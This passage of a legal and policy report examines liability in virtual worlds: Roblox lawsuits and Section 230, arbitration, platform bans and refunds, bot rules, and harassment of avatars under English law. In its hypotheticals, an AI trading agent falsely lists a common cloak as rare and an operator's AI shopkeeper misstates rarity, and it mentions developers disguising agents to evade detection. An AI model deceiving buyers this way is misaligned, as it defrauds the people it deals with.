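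The judge let other claims proceed, including those about missing age checks, weak parental controls, a failure to warn of known risks, default settings that let adults talk to children, and how Roblox uses its currency, Robux. The judge considered whether the company could fix the problem without altering what users publish, a test borrowed from federal litigation against social media companies.

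The test is hard to apply consistently. Roblox designs its chat filter just as it designs parental controls, yet the judge treated filter bypasses as protected by Section 230. The judge allowed the claim that Roblox should have switched off contact between adults and children by default, even though this would stop far more messages than a better filter. The judge held only that Section 230 did not clearly bar the surviving claims "at this early stage", so Iowa may still lose them.

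The state's deception claims are stronger because they concern Roblox's own words. Roblox relied on *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which a 15-year-old sued a dating app after four men he had met through it sexually assaulted him. The Ninth Circuit held that the app's statement that it was designed to create a "safe and secure environment" was not a specific promise, and that Section 230 protected the app. The Iowa judge accepted that some of Roblox's statements were equally vague. But Roblox had also claimed that thousands of trained staff protected users and that it reviewed every uploaded image, audio and video file for safety, and evidence can show whether those claims are true. The judge treated what Roblox told app stores to obtain its age ratings the same way.

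Roblox also argued that the consumer law did not apply because the platform is free. The judge answered that Roblox sells Robux for real money and earns money from users' data, and that exempting free services would leave a large gap in the law.

A California federal judge was less receptive to claims about a company's promises. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports on a proposed class action that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe while offering fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. The two rulings are compatible if Google's statements were as general as Grindr's.

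Los Angeles County has brought a suit much like Iowa's. *LACo Avoids 2 Challenges Against Roblox Over Child Exploitation Claims* (2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 Judge Dean Kitchens denied two Roblox motions and wrote that the county had shown "a probability of success on the merits" of the claims challenged in one of them. He still had to finalise the ruling at a September hearing, and Law360's *Roblox Struggles To Shake LA County Public Nuisance Suit* describes him only as "poised" to deny dismissal, so it is safer to call the ruling tentative.

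### The federal cases

When many similar lawsuits are pending in different federal courts, a panel of judges can assign them to one judge for pretrial proceedings, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation (MDL). The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* of 12 December 2025 placed 31 suits against Roblox before Chief Judge Richard Seeborg in northern California as MDL 3166. By June 2026 the MDL included more than 150 suits, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026).

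The families say that predators befriended children on Roblox and then moved the conversation to another service, such as Discord or Snapchat. They accuse Roblox of misrepresentation, negligence, failure to warn and defective design. The panel listed questions that the cases share, including what Roblox knew about predators, whether age checks would have stopped them, and whether an operator has any duty to protect users from other people's crimes. The panel did not answer them, because its order decides only which judge will handle the cases. It has kept the MDL fairly narrow. Its *Order Denying Transfer* (2026) left out a mother's suit about "grooming for violence" on Roblox and other platforms.

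In a separate federal case, parents say their children gambled with Robux on outside websites, and accuse Roblox and others of running an illegal gambling business. One of the sites, Bloxflip, has been trying to move the claims against it to arbitration. The trial judge refused, and in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined to uphold that refusal without a full appeal (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Denies Quick Win To Roblox Players' Parents On Arbitration Dispute* (2026)). At the later oral argument, the site's owner wanted a trial on whether the children had agreed to arbitrate. One judge asked whether he wanted nine-year-olds to testify about entering a contract, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*. The panel may still rule for the owner.

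### Appeals have to wait

Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta and other social media companies of addicting and harming young users. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that Section 230 barred only some of the claims, and Meta appealed at once. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal without deciding whether she was right.

A party in a federal case normally gets one appeal, after the final judgment. A narrow exception covers rulings that an appeal court could not put right later, such as one denying a defendant's right not to stand trial. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services such a right. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen disagreed. In her view, Section 230 provides an ordinary defence that the defendant did nothing unlawful, and a court can still recognise that defence after a trial. She added that when Congress wants to spare a defendant a trial, it says so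 explicitly.

An operator that loses an early argument over Section 230 may therefore have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before it can appeal. It can ask the trial judge for permission to appeal sooner, but Gonzalez Rogers had already refused Meta once. The ruling binds Seeborg in the Roblox MDL, but not the state court in Iowa.

The opinion also contains a reason for plaintiffs to be cautious. The Iowa judge took the test for design claims from an earlier ruling by Gonzalez Rogers. Nguyen notes that Gonzalez Rogers has since expressed "skepticism" about whether failure-to-warn claims can survive Section 230, and let them proceed only "for now".

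### Who gets a court

Roblox's terms, like Linden Lab's, require arbitration, and whether a judge enforces the clause depends heavily on the kind of harm.

The Garcia family accused Roblox of collecting children's personal data without proper consent, according to Top Class Actions (2026). On 11 February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) sent the case to arbitration. Unlike Linden Lab, Roblox had mentioned the arbitration clause directly below its "Sign Up" button. California lets minors cancel their contracts, but the Garcias' daughter continued to play for months after the family sued, and the judge held that she could not keep the benefits of the contract while escaping its burdens. Her parents' agreement also bound her. The family called the terms unconscionable but did not cite a specific clause, whereas Bragg had challenged his terms in detail.

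On 30 October 2025, by contrast, a California state judge refused to enforce Roblox's arbitration clause in a child sexual exploitation case (The Capitol Forum, *Judge Rules Roblox's Arbitration Agreement Unenforceable Under Federal Law*, 2025). A 2022 federal law lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment go to court even if they have agreed to arbitrate. Congress passed it with workplaces in mind, but a California judge held that it isn't limited to them (Field, *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated*, 2025). Another judge applied the law to Roblox and Discord in a case over the alleged kidnapping of a 10-year-old (The Capitol Forum, *Judge Denies Roblox's Motion to Compel Arbitration in 10-Year-Old's Alleged Kidnapping Case*, 2026). The companies are appealing such rulings.

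Roblox has lost for other reasons too. In September 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit held that Roblox had given up its right to arbitrate one proposed class action by first litigating for nearly a year (California Courts Newsroom's *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first* (2026)). But a month earlier a Los Angeles judge had tentatively sent four of five suits over video game addiction to arbitration, leaving out the fifth because Roblox had not shown that a parent agreed (Daily Journal's *Judge tentatively sends most video game addiction claims to arbitration* (2026)).

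The judge in the Garcias' case sent it to arbitration and so never considered whether Roblox's data practices were lawful. An arbitrator may decide that question, but the decision would not bind any court and might never become public. This matters for AI agents because most of the harm they do in a virtual economy will be financial, and the 2022 law does not help someone who has lost $400 to an agent, or whose own agent has lost it on a cloak. If operators keep placing their arbitration clauses next to the sign-up button, courts may get few chances to decide what operators owe these people.

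### Three cases with AI agents

For the operator, Ana's agent belongs to a third party. The buyer of the cloak might argue that the operator should have caught the false listing, but Section 230 should bar that claim because it concerns someone else's content. The buyer could reply that the statute covers only information provided by another "person or entity", and that perhaps no person wrote this description. But Ana set the agent to work and its developer built it, so a court could easily find either of them responsible "in whole or in part", which is all the statute requires. The operator does not need to prove which. The uncertainty about who acted, which makes it hard to hold Ana liable, therefore does little to weaken the operator's defense.

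The buyer would have a stronger claim over something the operator built or promised. If the operator guarantees that a human is behind every avatar but does nothing to check, the buyer can argue that it broke a specific promise. If an agent drains his account because the login system allows unlimited password guesses, his complaint is about security and has little to do with publishing. The Beijing court that ordered an operator to restore Li Hongchen's stolen virtual weapons based its ruling on similar security weaknesses.

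An operator might run the agent itself, for example as a shopkeeper who tells a customer that a common cloak is rare. Section 230 probably doesn't apply then, because the information came from the operator. The customer is in much the same position as Jake Moffatt was with Air Canada's chatbot. The operator might point out that another company trained the model, but the operator chose the model, gave it instructions and used it as the shopkeeper. The answer is less clear if the shopkeeper only repeats what players have written about the cloak, because a court would have to decide whether the false part came from the players or from the agent's summary.

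In the third case, thirty players report an outsider's agent for selling fake rare items, and the operator does nothing. In the United States, such warnings often don't make the operator liable. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected a service that knew about harmful posts and was slow to remove them. The judges feared that operators would otherwise delete anything that anyone complained about. Under European Union law, by contrast, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly.

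Warnings can still matter in an American court if the claim is about something other than removal. Thirty reports would help prove that the operator knew its trading system let sellers invent an item's rarity, and that it could have displayed the true rarity automatically. They would also make it hard for the operator to defend a promise to investigate every report. However, a player who wants the agent removed depends mainly on the operator's moderation tools and its willingness to use them.

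### The operators' case

Roblox denies the allegations and says it built the platform with safety at its core. It has introduced dozens of safety changes since 2024, including limits on who can talk to young children. It calls its arbitration agreement "consumer friendly and cost effective", which may be true for a small claim if the company pays the fees.

The operators' best argument is their scale. Roblox has more daily users than most countries have residents, and even a very good filter will miss thousands of messages. If each miss could lead to a trial, a large operator would remove anything doubtful and a small one might close its chat. Congress worried about this in 1996, and the Ninth Circuit's refusal to hear early appeals makes weak lawsuits more expensive. Liability for specific promises can also backfire, because a company that is sued for stating how many moderators it employs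 may stop disclosing the number.

This argument is convincing for individual messages and listings, but much less so for a default setting, which the operator chooses once for everybody. An operator can decide whether strangers may contact a nine-year-old without reading millions of messages.

Operators can also object that a duty to keep out harmful AI agents assumes they can recognise them. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard that is when a developer disguises its agent as an ordinary browser. An operator that had to catch every agent might demand identity documents from all its users, most of whom are people who have done nothing wrong. Limits that apply to every account would be cheaper and less intrusive. For example, a one-day hold on large trades by new sellers would slow down a dishonest agent even if no one had detected it.

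## How platforms punish and compensate under their own rules

Most complaints in virtual worlds go to the operator and never reach a court. Linden Lab receives 350 to 400 abuse reports a day in Second Life, according to modemworld.me's *June 2026 SL Trust and Safety User Group meeting* (2026), a blogger's notes of a public meeting with the company's staff. The federal litigation against Roblox collected fewer lawsuits than that in its first six months. Operators' decisions do not bind courts, and most of the evidence about them comes from the operators themselves. But these decisions show which remedies are practical when nobody knows who is behind the offending account.

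### Logs, bans and refunds

An operator's main advantage over a court is its server log, a record of what each account did. CCP, the company behind the space game EVE Online, explained in *Reimbursement Policy updated* that its staff would restore a player's losses if the logs confirmed a bug or server fault, and would usually refuse otherwise. When someone reports a hacked Second Life account, Linden Lab puts it on hold and investigates the transactions, according to its *What To Do If Your Account Has Been Compromised*.

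Operators punish more readily than they compensate. Blizzard, which runs World of Warcraft, acts against any scam it can verify but will not restore gold or items lost in deals it does not support, such as bets at a player's casino. Linden Lab states in *Transactions and disputes between Residents* that it will not settle disputes over any bargain between users, including complaints that a buyer did not receive what the seller promised. It suggests that people who hire someone pay part of the fee in advance and the rest on delivery. Under these rules, the buyer of Ana's cloak would get no refund.

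Reversing a transfer can also hurt someone innocent. Engadget's *Peering Inside* (2008) describes a Second Life user called Jay who bought Linden dollars from an outside exchange. Linden Lab removed them, telling him that someone had paid for them with a stolen credit card, and he lost US$110.

### LambdaMOO's ballots

LambdaMOO was a text-only virtual world where users typed commands to move through a fictional mansion and read descriptions of what other characters did there. Julian Dibbell, a journalist and LambdaMOO user, described its best-known crisis in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). He did not see the attack but attended the meeting that followed.

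One night in March 1993, a user called Mr. Bungle ran a program known as a voodoo doll, which made other characters appear to do things their users had not typed. People in the crowded living room read descriptions of these characters performing sexual and violent acts. Someone threw Mr. Bungle out of the room, but the doll worked at a distance, and he continued until another user trapped his character in a virtual cage.

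LambdaMOO had a blocking command, @gag, that hid one user's messages from another. It would have kept the victims from reading the descriptions, but everyone else in the room would still have seen them. It also could not help until the first messages had arrived.

A victim asked the administrators, called wizards, to delete Mr. Bungle's account, and as many as 50 users supported such a penalty within a day. But the wizards had announced four months earlier that they would only carry out the community's decisions, and the community had no way to make decisions. About 30 people met on the third evening. Mr. Bungle attended and told them that his acts had no consequence for his real life. The meeting ended without a decision, and a wizard then deleted the account on his own initiative.

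Pavel Curtis, LambdaMOO's main designer, responded with petitions and ballots that bound the wizards. A petition needed ten signatures before a wizard would check it, and a ballot needed a two-to-one majority to pass, according to a history published by Stanford University. Users could also bring cases against one another before judges both sides accepted.

This lasted about three years. A proposed bill of rights failed, partly because few users cared about politics, and in May 1996 the wizards took back control, according to Stanford University. In a statement reproduced in *Shutdown-petition*, they explained that the line between technical and social decisions "is not a clear one, and never can be". Users who objected could petition for a vote on closing LambdaMOO, and a tie would close it.

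The wizards' experience suggests that an operator cannot avoid governing a virtual world, because even leaving a program like the voodoo doll in place affects what users can do to one another. It was easy to tell who had acted in that case, and nobody blamed the victims for what their characters appeared to do, since they had neither typed the words nor let Mr. Bungle control the characters. Ana did not type the cloak's false description either, but she gave the agent her account.

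### A bank inside Second Life

Ginko Financial, a bank run inside Second Life, offered interest of more than 40%. In the summer of 2007 Linden Lab banned gambling, which wiped out about 5% of the virtual economy, and Ginko later collapsed in a bank run, according to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007). Ginko reportedly owed its customers more than US$750,000 (Finextra, *Second Life cracks down on unregulated banks*).

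Linden Lab denied responsibility for losses in the currency it had issued. Ginsu Yoon, one of its vice presidents, told MIT Technology Review that people should use the available tools "to make sure you are dealing with a trusted party".

Linden Lab changed the rules a few months later. From 22 January 2008, nobody could offer interest or a direct return on investment through an object such as a cash machine without a government registration or a bank charter, according to the announcement quoted in Princeton CITP's *Second Life Welcomes Bank Regulators*. Linden Lab's *Policy regarding inworld banks* warns that offenders may lose their accounts and land, and explains that a "deposit" had only ever been a transfer of currency from one user to another. Linden Lab considered licensing banks to be a government's job.

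The new rule did not repay Ginko's depositors, and Finextra reported that news of it sent customers of other Second Life banks rushing to withdraw their money. But Linden Lab could enforce the rule, because its staff can recognise a machine that pays interest without auditing the bank behind it. An operator cannot check the judgement of every AI agent that invests other players' money, but it could similarly require a licence from anyone who offers a return, whether a person or a program picks the investments.

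### The scams EVE Online allows

EVE Online's *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* states that scams, confidence tricks and theft do not break the game's rules unless the scammer pretends to be raising money for charity. Kotaku quotes a support page saying that CCP's staff can do nothing for the victim. Some people join because the game allows scams and theft. In *Currin Trading*, a player recalls reading a magazine article about a theft of 20 billion ISK, the game's currency. He says the article attracted tens of thousands of new players, and it made him want to steal even more.

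CCP forbids a few scams, partly for its own benefit. In one, the scammer used fabricated data from the wallet API, the interface that lets outside programs read a player's wallet. Victims thought a bug had made a transfer fail and complained to customer support. CCP banned this scam in EVE Online's *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API*, alongside scams that use exploits or character transfers.

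Hacking an account and selling game goods for real money are also forbidden. EVE Online's *Team Security* (2022) describes a player who pays an outside website for a character that turns out to be stolen. CCP returns the character to its original owner, so the buyer loses both the character and the money. A player who buys ISK this way loses the same amount from his wallet, which often leaves a negative balance, according to EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026).

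CCP's security team wrote that everything on these websites comes from card fraud, hacked accounts and bot farms, and added "No exception". But the same post describes ordinary players selling characters they have owned for years. CCP sells a token called PLEX that players can exchange for ISK, so these websites compete with it.

If Ana's agent sold the common cloak in EVE Online, the rules would probably allow its lie, and the buyer could hardly claim he had not agreed to the risk. CCP would be more likely to object to the use of an agent than to the lie.

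### Who answers for a bot

Operators disagree about whether automated players belong in their worlds. RuneScape's games are "meant to be played by humans", and a first offence is likely to bring a ban, according to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Code of Conduct*. Under its 2022 policy, CCP banned players for three days for a first offence and permanently for a second. Linden Lab allows bots in Second Life if their owners declare them, and defines a bot as any program that automates access through the interfaces built for Linden Lab's own software. That definition covers an AI agent that plays through those interfaces.

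CCP's wording leaves more room for argument, because it prohibits software that helps a player acquire things faster than ordinary play would. An owner might argue that her agent plays no faster than she does, though that would be hard to maintain if the agent plays all night. CCP's terms also forbid letting anyone else use the account.

Under all these rules, as under Ana's terms, the account holder is responsible for the bot whatever she intended. This is close to strict liability, the legal term for responsibility without fault. CCP, for example, bans every account associated with a player if it catches one of them using a bot. Such rules are quick to apply, but under them it makes no difference what the developer could have prevented.

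In *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, a Second Life user called Bumping Pixels proposed that every bot be linked to a main account run by its human owner, who would have to confirm the link. A bot without such a link could not log in. A similar rule for AI agents would give a platform operator somebody to contact while an agent was still trading.

Bot owners do not always know what the rules allow. At the June 2026 meeting, users asked which bots could still collect data in Second Life after a ban on a group called BonnieBots. A Linden Lab supervisor offered to look through the company's policies for something to publish. Staff at the chat network Libera.Chat decided not to name examples of forbidden AI agents, because they believed that agents and their owners would conclude that the rules did not apply to anything missing from the list. They leaned towards requiring a label on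 messages written by language models, but postponed the decision until a meeting planned for January 2027.

### Counting bans

Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) reports 4.29 million bans in Old School RuneScape that year and the removal of 26.8 trillion gold pieces. At the black-market rate in the Lakeman indictment, which dates from 2018, that much gold would be worth about £20 million.

However, the number of bans can differ from the number of bots. CCP gives the example of 3,165 accounts banned for automation, some of which were not used to break the rules but were associated with a player whose other account was. One offence can also fit two categories, as when a bot advertises ISK for sale. CCP finds hundreds or thousands of accounts created automatically within a short time, and bans most of them before they enter the game. The total can therefore rise because there are more bots, detection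 has improved, or one person has opened a thousand accounts, and it excludes bots that were never caught.

Figures on wrongful bans are even harder to interpret. PC Gamer (2024) reported that Jagex was banning about 67,000 accounts a week and had found only 38 wrongful bans through appeals so far that year. That count includes only the mistakes Jagex accepted on appeal, and an innocent player may never appeal, or may lose, so the low figure is limited evidence that Jagex is careful. Jagex relaunched the appeals process in September 2025 and had handled 89,000 appeals by the time of its annual roundup. A person reviews each appeal, normally in two stages, according to Jagex's *Player Support Roadmap*.

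In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge online platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. In the Act's first two years, platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). That percentage leaves out decisions that nobody contested, so it is not comparable with 38 mistakes among all of Jagex's bans. But it is a reason to doubt that automated or hurried moderation is nearly always right.

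According to Roblox's *2024 Digital Services Act Transparency Report*, the company acted on only one report of illegal content on the basis of local law. Its staff check such reports against the company's own standards first and nearly always remove the content on that ground, so they rarely need to decide whether it was illegal.

### Applying this to Ana's agent

Suppose the buyer of the cloak complains the next morning. The operator can read the false description in its log, take $400 from Ana's account, return the cloak to her and suspend the agent the same day. It does not have to decide whether software can lie or what Ana knew. For a small loss, this process is far better than any remedy a court could offer.

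The operator should put this power in its terms before using it. Quoine lost in court after reversing trades that its own terms had made final. The operator also has to act before the agent spends the $400, because taking the money from whoever has it next would repeat what happened to Jay. CCP's negative balances avoid this by leaving the debt with the account that broke the rules, but this works only if the owner wants to keep the account.

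A banned user can often open another account. Mr. Bungle returned to LambdaMOO within days as Dr. Jest, using a new internet account, and a petition to expel him again gathered 52 signatures without reaching a ballot. CCP admits that the organised sellers it bans come back with new accounts, and in June 2026 Linden Lab's staff discussed harassers who do the same. An AI agent could make this problem worse by opening accounts itself.

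An operator could take a $500 security deposit from anyone who registers an agent and use it to pay victims. A ban would then cost the owner money. The deposit would cover one cloak but not twenty sold overnight, so it would have to rise with the amount the agent trades. Owners could avoid paying by disguising their agents, which Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing. They would have more reason to register if registered agents could make larger trades.

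Exclusion also works less well when many people use the same agent. Banning Ana doesn't fix a fault that leads other customers' agents to sell common cloaks as rare ones, and banning the software punishes customers whose agents have done nothing wrong. CCP sometimes treats an offender's hardware as malicious, which makes it hard for him to return. If Ana's agent runs on its developer's servers, the same measure could shut out every other customer. The operator would do better to tell the developer what went wrong, since only the developer can correct it for everyone.

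These remedies are fast partly because the accused get very little protection. CCP will not show players its logs, because they would reveal how it detects bots. It has some reason to distrust excuses. In one of its examples, a player blames an illegal purchase on a cat walking across the keyboard, unaware that the seller has already confessed. "My agent did it" may sound similar, but it will sometimes be true, and Ana may then need the logs to make a claim against the developer. The buyer has a similar problem, because Linden Lab does not share the details of an investigation with the person who complained, according to its *When to file an abuse report*.

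More staff would help only up to a point. In 2018 about five Linden Lab employees handled more than 1,000 abuse reports a week, according to modemworld.me's *2018 SL UG updates #38/2* (2018). By June 2026 the number of reports had more than doubled, and the company said it still did not hand them to AI tools. People can check hundreds of reports a day, but they might not keep up with the complaints that thousands of trading agents could cause or write.

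Ana could ask the operator to reconsider, but the operator may have a stake in the answer. If its marketplace let sellers invent an item's rarity, blaming Ana is easier than admitting a design fault. The judge in *Bragg* objected to Linden Lab's power to freeze accounts on suspicion. European law provides for independent bodies to review platforms' decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six social media services and no virtual worlds among those it covers. An operator that wants to use fast reversals against AI agents could offer a similar outside review and give both sides the records of the disputed trade without revealing how it detects bots.

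## Harassment of avatars: surveys, police investigations and criminal law

Harassment is harder to remedy than theft, because an operator can reverse a sale but cannot undo a threat that someone has already read. It is also harder to measure, because nothing with a market price is lost. Most of the evidence comes from social virtual reality (VR), where people wearing headsets meet as avatars, talk aloud and move their avatars' hands by moving their own. Surveys and interviews show that many users have bad experiences there. Whether those experiences are crimes depends on laws that Parliament wrote mostly for people in the same room or people sending messages.

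### What users report

For *The metaverse* (2023), Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 5,304 adults from commercial online panels in late 2022. It counted 259 of them as metaverse users because, in the past year, they had interacted with others in a virtual environment while using a headset or haptics (suits, gloves and other devices that let the wearer feel what happens to the avatar). Of these users, 71% reported at least one negative experience. The most common were being left out by others (23%), being called offensive names (21%) and receiving repeated unwanted messages (16%). Unwanted touching through haptics was reported by 9%, and 6% said that someone had made a sexually explicit avatar or image of them without consent.

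The 71% therefore combines snubs with threats and sexual abuse. It also comes from people who chose to join survey panels, so the regulator's margin of error of six percentage points is only a rough guide. The regulator removed or recoded contradictory answers, but confusion probably remained, because 44% of the users said they had worn a haptic suit, an expensive and uncommon device. The games they named most often were Minecraft and Fortnite, which people mostly play on ordinary screens.

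The criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed a much larger, nationally representative sample of 5,005 American teenagers aged 13 to 17. The Cyberbullying Research Center's *Metaverse risks and harms among US youth* covers how much the teenagers used VR, what harm they experienced there, how they protected themselves and whether boys' and girls' experiences differed. Galoustian's *Dangers of the Metaverse and VR for U.S. Youth* (2024) reports that about 44% had received hate speech or slurs, almost 19% had experienced sexual harassment and 18% had experienced grooming or predatory behaviour. Girls reported sexual harassment and grooming more often than boys.

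Science News Explores' *For teens, virtual reality worlds aren’t all fun and games* gives the figures for bullying and trolling as shares of teenagers who use VR, not of everyone surveyed. About a third of the sample owned a headset. If users are roughly as common as owners, 19% of users would be about 6% of American teenagers.

Another widely quoted figure is that abuse happens every seven minutes. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers watched 11.5 hours of footage from the app VRChat and counted 100 possible violations of Facebook's VR policies. These included bullying as well as sexual harassment and grooming, according to Ms. Magazine's *The Dark Side of Virtual Reality* (2022). *From Virtual Rape to Meta-rape*, by the legal scholars McGlynn and Rigotti (2025), cites the same research as showing "sexual harassment and abuse every seven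 minutes", which is narrower than what the researchers counted. The figure is a rate for some recorded rooms and does not measure the share of users who were harassed.

Interviews are better than surveys at showing what happens. Schulenberg, Freeman and colleagues interviewed 31 women, mostly in the United States, for *Creepy Towards My Avatar Body, Creepy Towards My Body* (2023). They asked how harassment in social VR compares with harassment in older games and how the women deal with it. The paper also cites a 2018 industry survey in which 49% of women reported at least one instance of sexual harassment in social VR. That survey covered regular users, so it would have missed anyone who left after a single bad experience. Interview studies can miss serious cases too. *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users* (2024) says that its own exclusion rules kept out people whom VR harassment had deeply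 affected.

Users also disagree about what harassment is. *I Have Abused Someone Who Abused Me* is based on interviews with 12 people who had been both victims of harassment and accused of it. Such people may be counting different things when they answer the same survey question.

### Distress and legal injury

The Australian regulator asked 202 people who had reported an incident how much it had affected them. Of these, 49% described a moderate to extreme effect on their mental or emotional wellbeing. Each person answered about all their incidents together, so the regulator could not separate the effect of a slur, for example, from that of an unwanted touch. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* cites a review of 85 studies that reports panic, shame and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself) after harassment in VR.

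This evidence gives good reason to believe the distress is real, but the law defines injury more narrowly. English courts accept that a recognised psychiatric illness can be bodily harm, but fear or distress alone is not, and a questionnaire is not enough to diagnose an illness. Most of the relevant offences also depend on what the accused knew or intended, and a survey of victims provides little evidence of that.

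### Investigations in Belgium and Britain

In 2007 the Belgian federal police opened an inquiry into an incident in Second Life in which, according to McGlynn and Rigotti, one avatar took control of another and simulated sex with it without consent. *Exploring the Darkverse* reports that prosecutors asked the Federal Computer Crime Unit to go to the scene in the virtual world. The inquiry ended without charges. The case resembles the attack in LambdaMOO, in which a program made other people's characters appear to act.

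The British case became public on 1 January 2024, when the Daily Mail reported that police were investigating a "virtual rape". A girl under 16 was wearing a headset in a VR game when a group of men attacked her avatar. Police said she had no physical injuries but had suffered psychological trauma like that of someone raped in the physical world. This comparison, made by a police officer in a newspaper, is weaker evidence than a medical report, but it is a good reason to investigate.

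Legal experts told TNW that a prosecution was unlikely (*Why sexual assaults in the metaverse are so hard to prosecute*, 2024). More than a year later, McGlynn and Rigotti mentioned no charges in the case and wrote that criminal investigations had "yielded little".

### Touching someone through an avatar

Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, rape requires penetration with a penis, and sexual assault requires intentional sexual touching of another person. Kingsley Napley's *Policing the metaverse* (2024), written by criminal lawyers, concludes that nobody physically touches anybody in the metaverse. The players may be in different countries, and the attacker moves only an image. A court could get around this by treating avatars as legal persons, so that one could assault another. The lawyers expect judges to leave such a large step to Parliament, since it might also make theft and vandalism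 inside a game crimes.

McGlynn and Rigotti argue that existing law could cover victims who wear haptic equipment. The Act says that touching includes touching "with anything else" and "through anything", which lawyers take to include touching with an object or through clothes. If an attacker moves his avatar's hand and a motor in the victim's vest presses on her chest, he has arguably touched her by means of the vest. Kingsley Napley also mentions this possibility.

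This reading of the Act is sensible, but it would help few victims. Someone with an ordinary headset feels no pressure on her body, and press reports of the British case mention only a headset. The touching must also be intentional, and an attacker who did not know about the vest could say he meant only to move an image.

The response to cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted genital images, suggests that prosecutors would be cautious too. The 2003 Act already prohibited intentional exposure of the genitals, and its wording did not limit the offence to physical exposure. McGlynn and Rigotti point out that the authorities still refused to apply it to images sent online, and Parliament had to create a separate offence in 2023.

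### Offences that need no touching

The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment and that the offender knows, or ought to know, is harassment. The conduct has to be "oppressive and unacceptable", not just unattractive or unreasonable. The Act also contains offences of stalking and of putting someone in fear of violence. None of these offences requires physical contact, so they could cover a man who follows a woman's avatar from room to room making sexual threats. They could also cover what McGlynn and Rigotti call "shadow presence", in which a user deliberately stays near a victim who has blocked them.

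A course of conduct normally means at least two occasions. Kingsley Napley's lawyers say that these can be close together, but that a single attack, however horrible, may be hard to prosecute under this Act. The British case may have been a single attack.

Some offences can be committed with a single message. The Communications Act 2003 prohibits grossly offensive, indecent or menacing messages on public networks. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a threat of death, rape or serious injury if the sender intends the recipient to fear that someone will carry it out, or is reckless about whether the recipient will fear this. Because the girl in the British case was under 16, a lawyer at Reed Smith suggested to TNW that police might use the offence of sexual communication with a child. Prosecutors would have to show that an adult sought sexual gratification and did not reasonably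 believe she was 16 or older. The second point could be difficult to prove if he could see only a cartoon figure.

### The argument for "meta-rape"

McGlynn and Rigotti want to replace "virtual rape" with "meta-rape" because "virtual" suggests that nothing real happened. By "meta-rape" they mean any non-consensual, intrusive sexual conduct in the metaverse that someone commits or experiences through an avatar. They chose "rape" to convey seriousness and the fact that most victims are women, and compare their term to "rape culture", which also covers much more than rape. They do not intend "meta-rape" to be the name of an offence.

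Their main claim about harm is that users identify with their avatars, so a sexual act against the avatar violates the user's sexual autonomy, even if she suffers no illness afterwards. In 2016, Jordan Belamire described being groped in the VR game QuiVr, where only her voice identified her as a woman. She said the psychological trauma was about the same as when someone had groped her physically. In 2021, a group of male avatars surrounded and harassed Nina Patel in Meta's Horizon Worlds. She froze and could not turn on the safety features.

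McGlynn and Rigotti sort the conduct into five groups and match the law to each:

- Sexual contact between avatars could be sexual assault if haptics make the victim feel it.
- Harassment without contact, such as sexual gestures, threats and pursuit, could fall under the 1997 Act if it is repeated.
- Recording or sharing sexual images of avatars mostly needs new law, because existing offences refer to images of a "person".
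- Acts specific to virtual worlds, such as moving one's avatar through another's body or hijacking it, might count as part of a course of harassment but are otherwise hard to prosecute.
- The fifth group is empty, and is for kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of yet.

In the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Parliament made it an offence to create, or ask someone to create, a sexual image of an adult without consent. The offence applies only if the image looks like a photograph or film of that person, and most avatars do not.

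McGlynn proposes a general offence of "intimate intrusions" that would apply in streets, on phones and in virtual worlds. One model is Swedish law, which prohibits molesting someone "by word or deed" in a way likely to violate their sexual integrity. Another is a 2012 proposal from Hong Kong's law reform body covering sexual acts likely to cause "fear, degradation or harm". McGlynn and Rigotti prefer a general offence to one for virtual assault because a general offence would not depend on a particular technology. They also reject an American proposal that would require proof of emotional harm, because victims would have to expose their private lives in court to prove it.

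### Objections

Some feminists oppose creating any new offences because they think doing so mainly strengthens a punitive state. McGlynn and Rigotti answer that victims of newer kinds of abuse should have the same choice to go to the police as everyone else. They add that criminal law expresses what society considers wrong, and that it should work alongside civil claims, education and better-run platforms. This is a good answer to the claim that the law should do nothing, but a less convincing defence of an offence worded so broadly. Avatars pass through one another by accident in crowded rooms, and users should be able to tell in advance which intrusions are crimes. Requiring proof that the accused knew the other person objected would remove much of the problem.

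Players who agree to one kind of fictional violence have not agreed to everything, which weakens another objection, that characters in games are shot and robbed all the time without anyone calling the police. Belamire had agreed to take part in a battle in QuiVr, an archery game, but not to have a stranger chase her and grab at her avatar's crotch. The objection is much stronger in a world for adults whose members have chosen sexual role-play. A court would then need to look at what the participants had agreed to before it could call an act abusive.

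Critics also say that the victim can escape by taking off the headset, while a person under physical attack has no such option. McGlynn and Rigotti reply that some victims freeze, and that leaving means giving up a place where people work and meet friends. Removing the headset also ends an attack only after it has begun. Still, the ability to leave is a real difference, as is the absence of any risk of physical injury or pregnancy. McGlynn and Rigotti warn against ranking kinds of sexual violence by how physical they are. That may be wise when listening to victims, but courts have to rank offences when sentencing. An act can deserve punishment without deserving the same punishment as rape, and using a single word for everything from rape jokes to hijacked avatars obscures that distinction.

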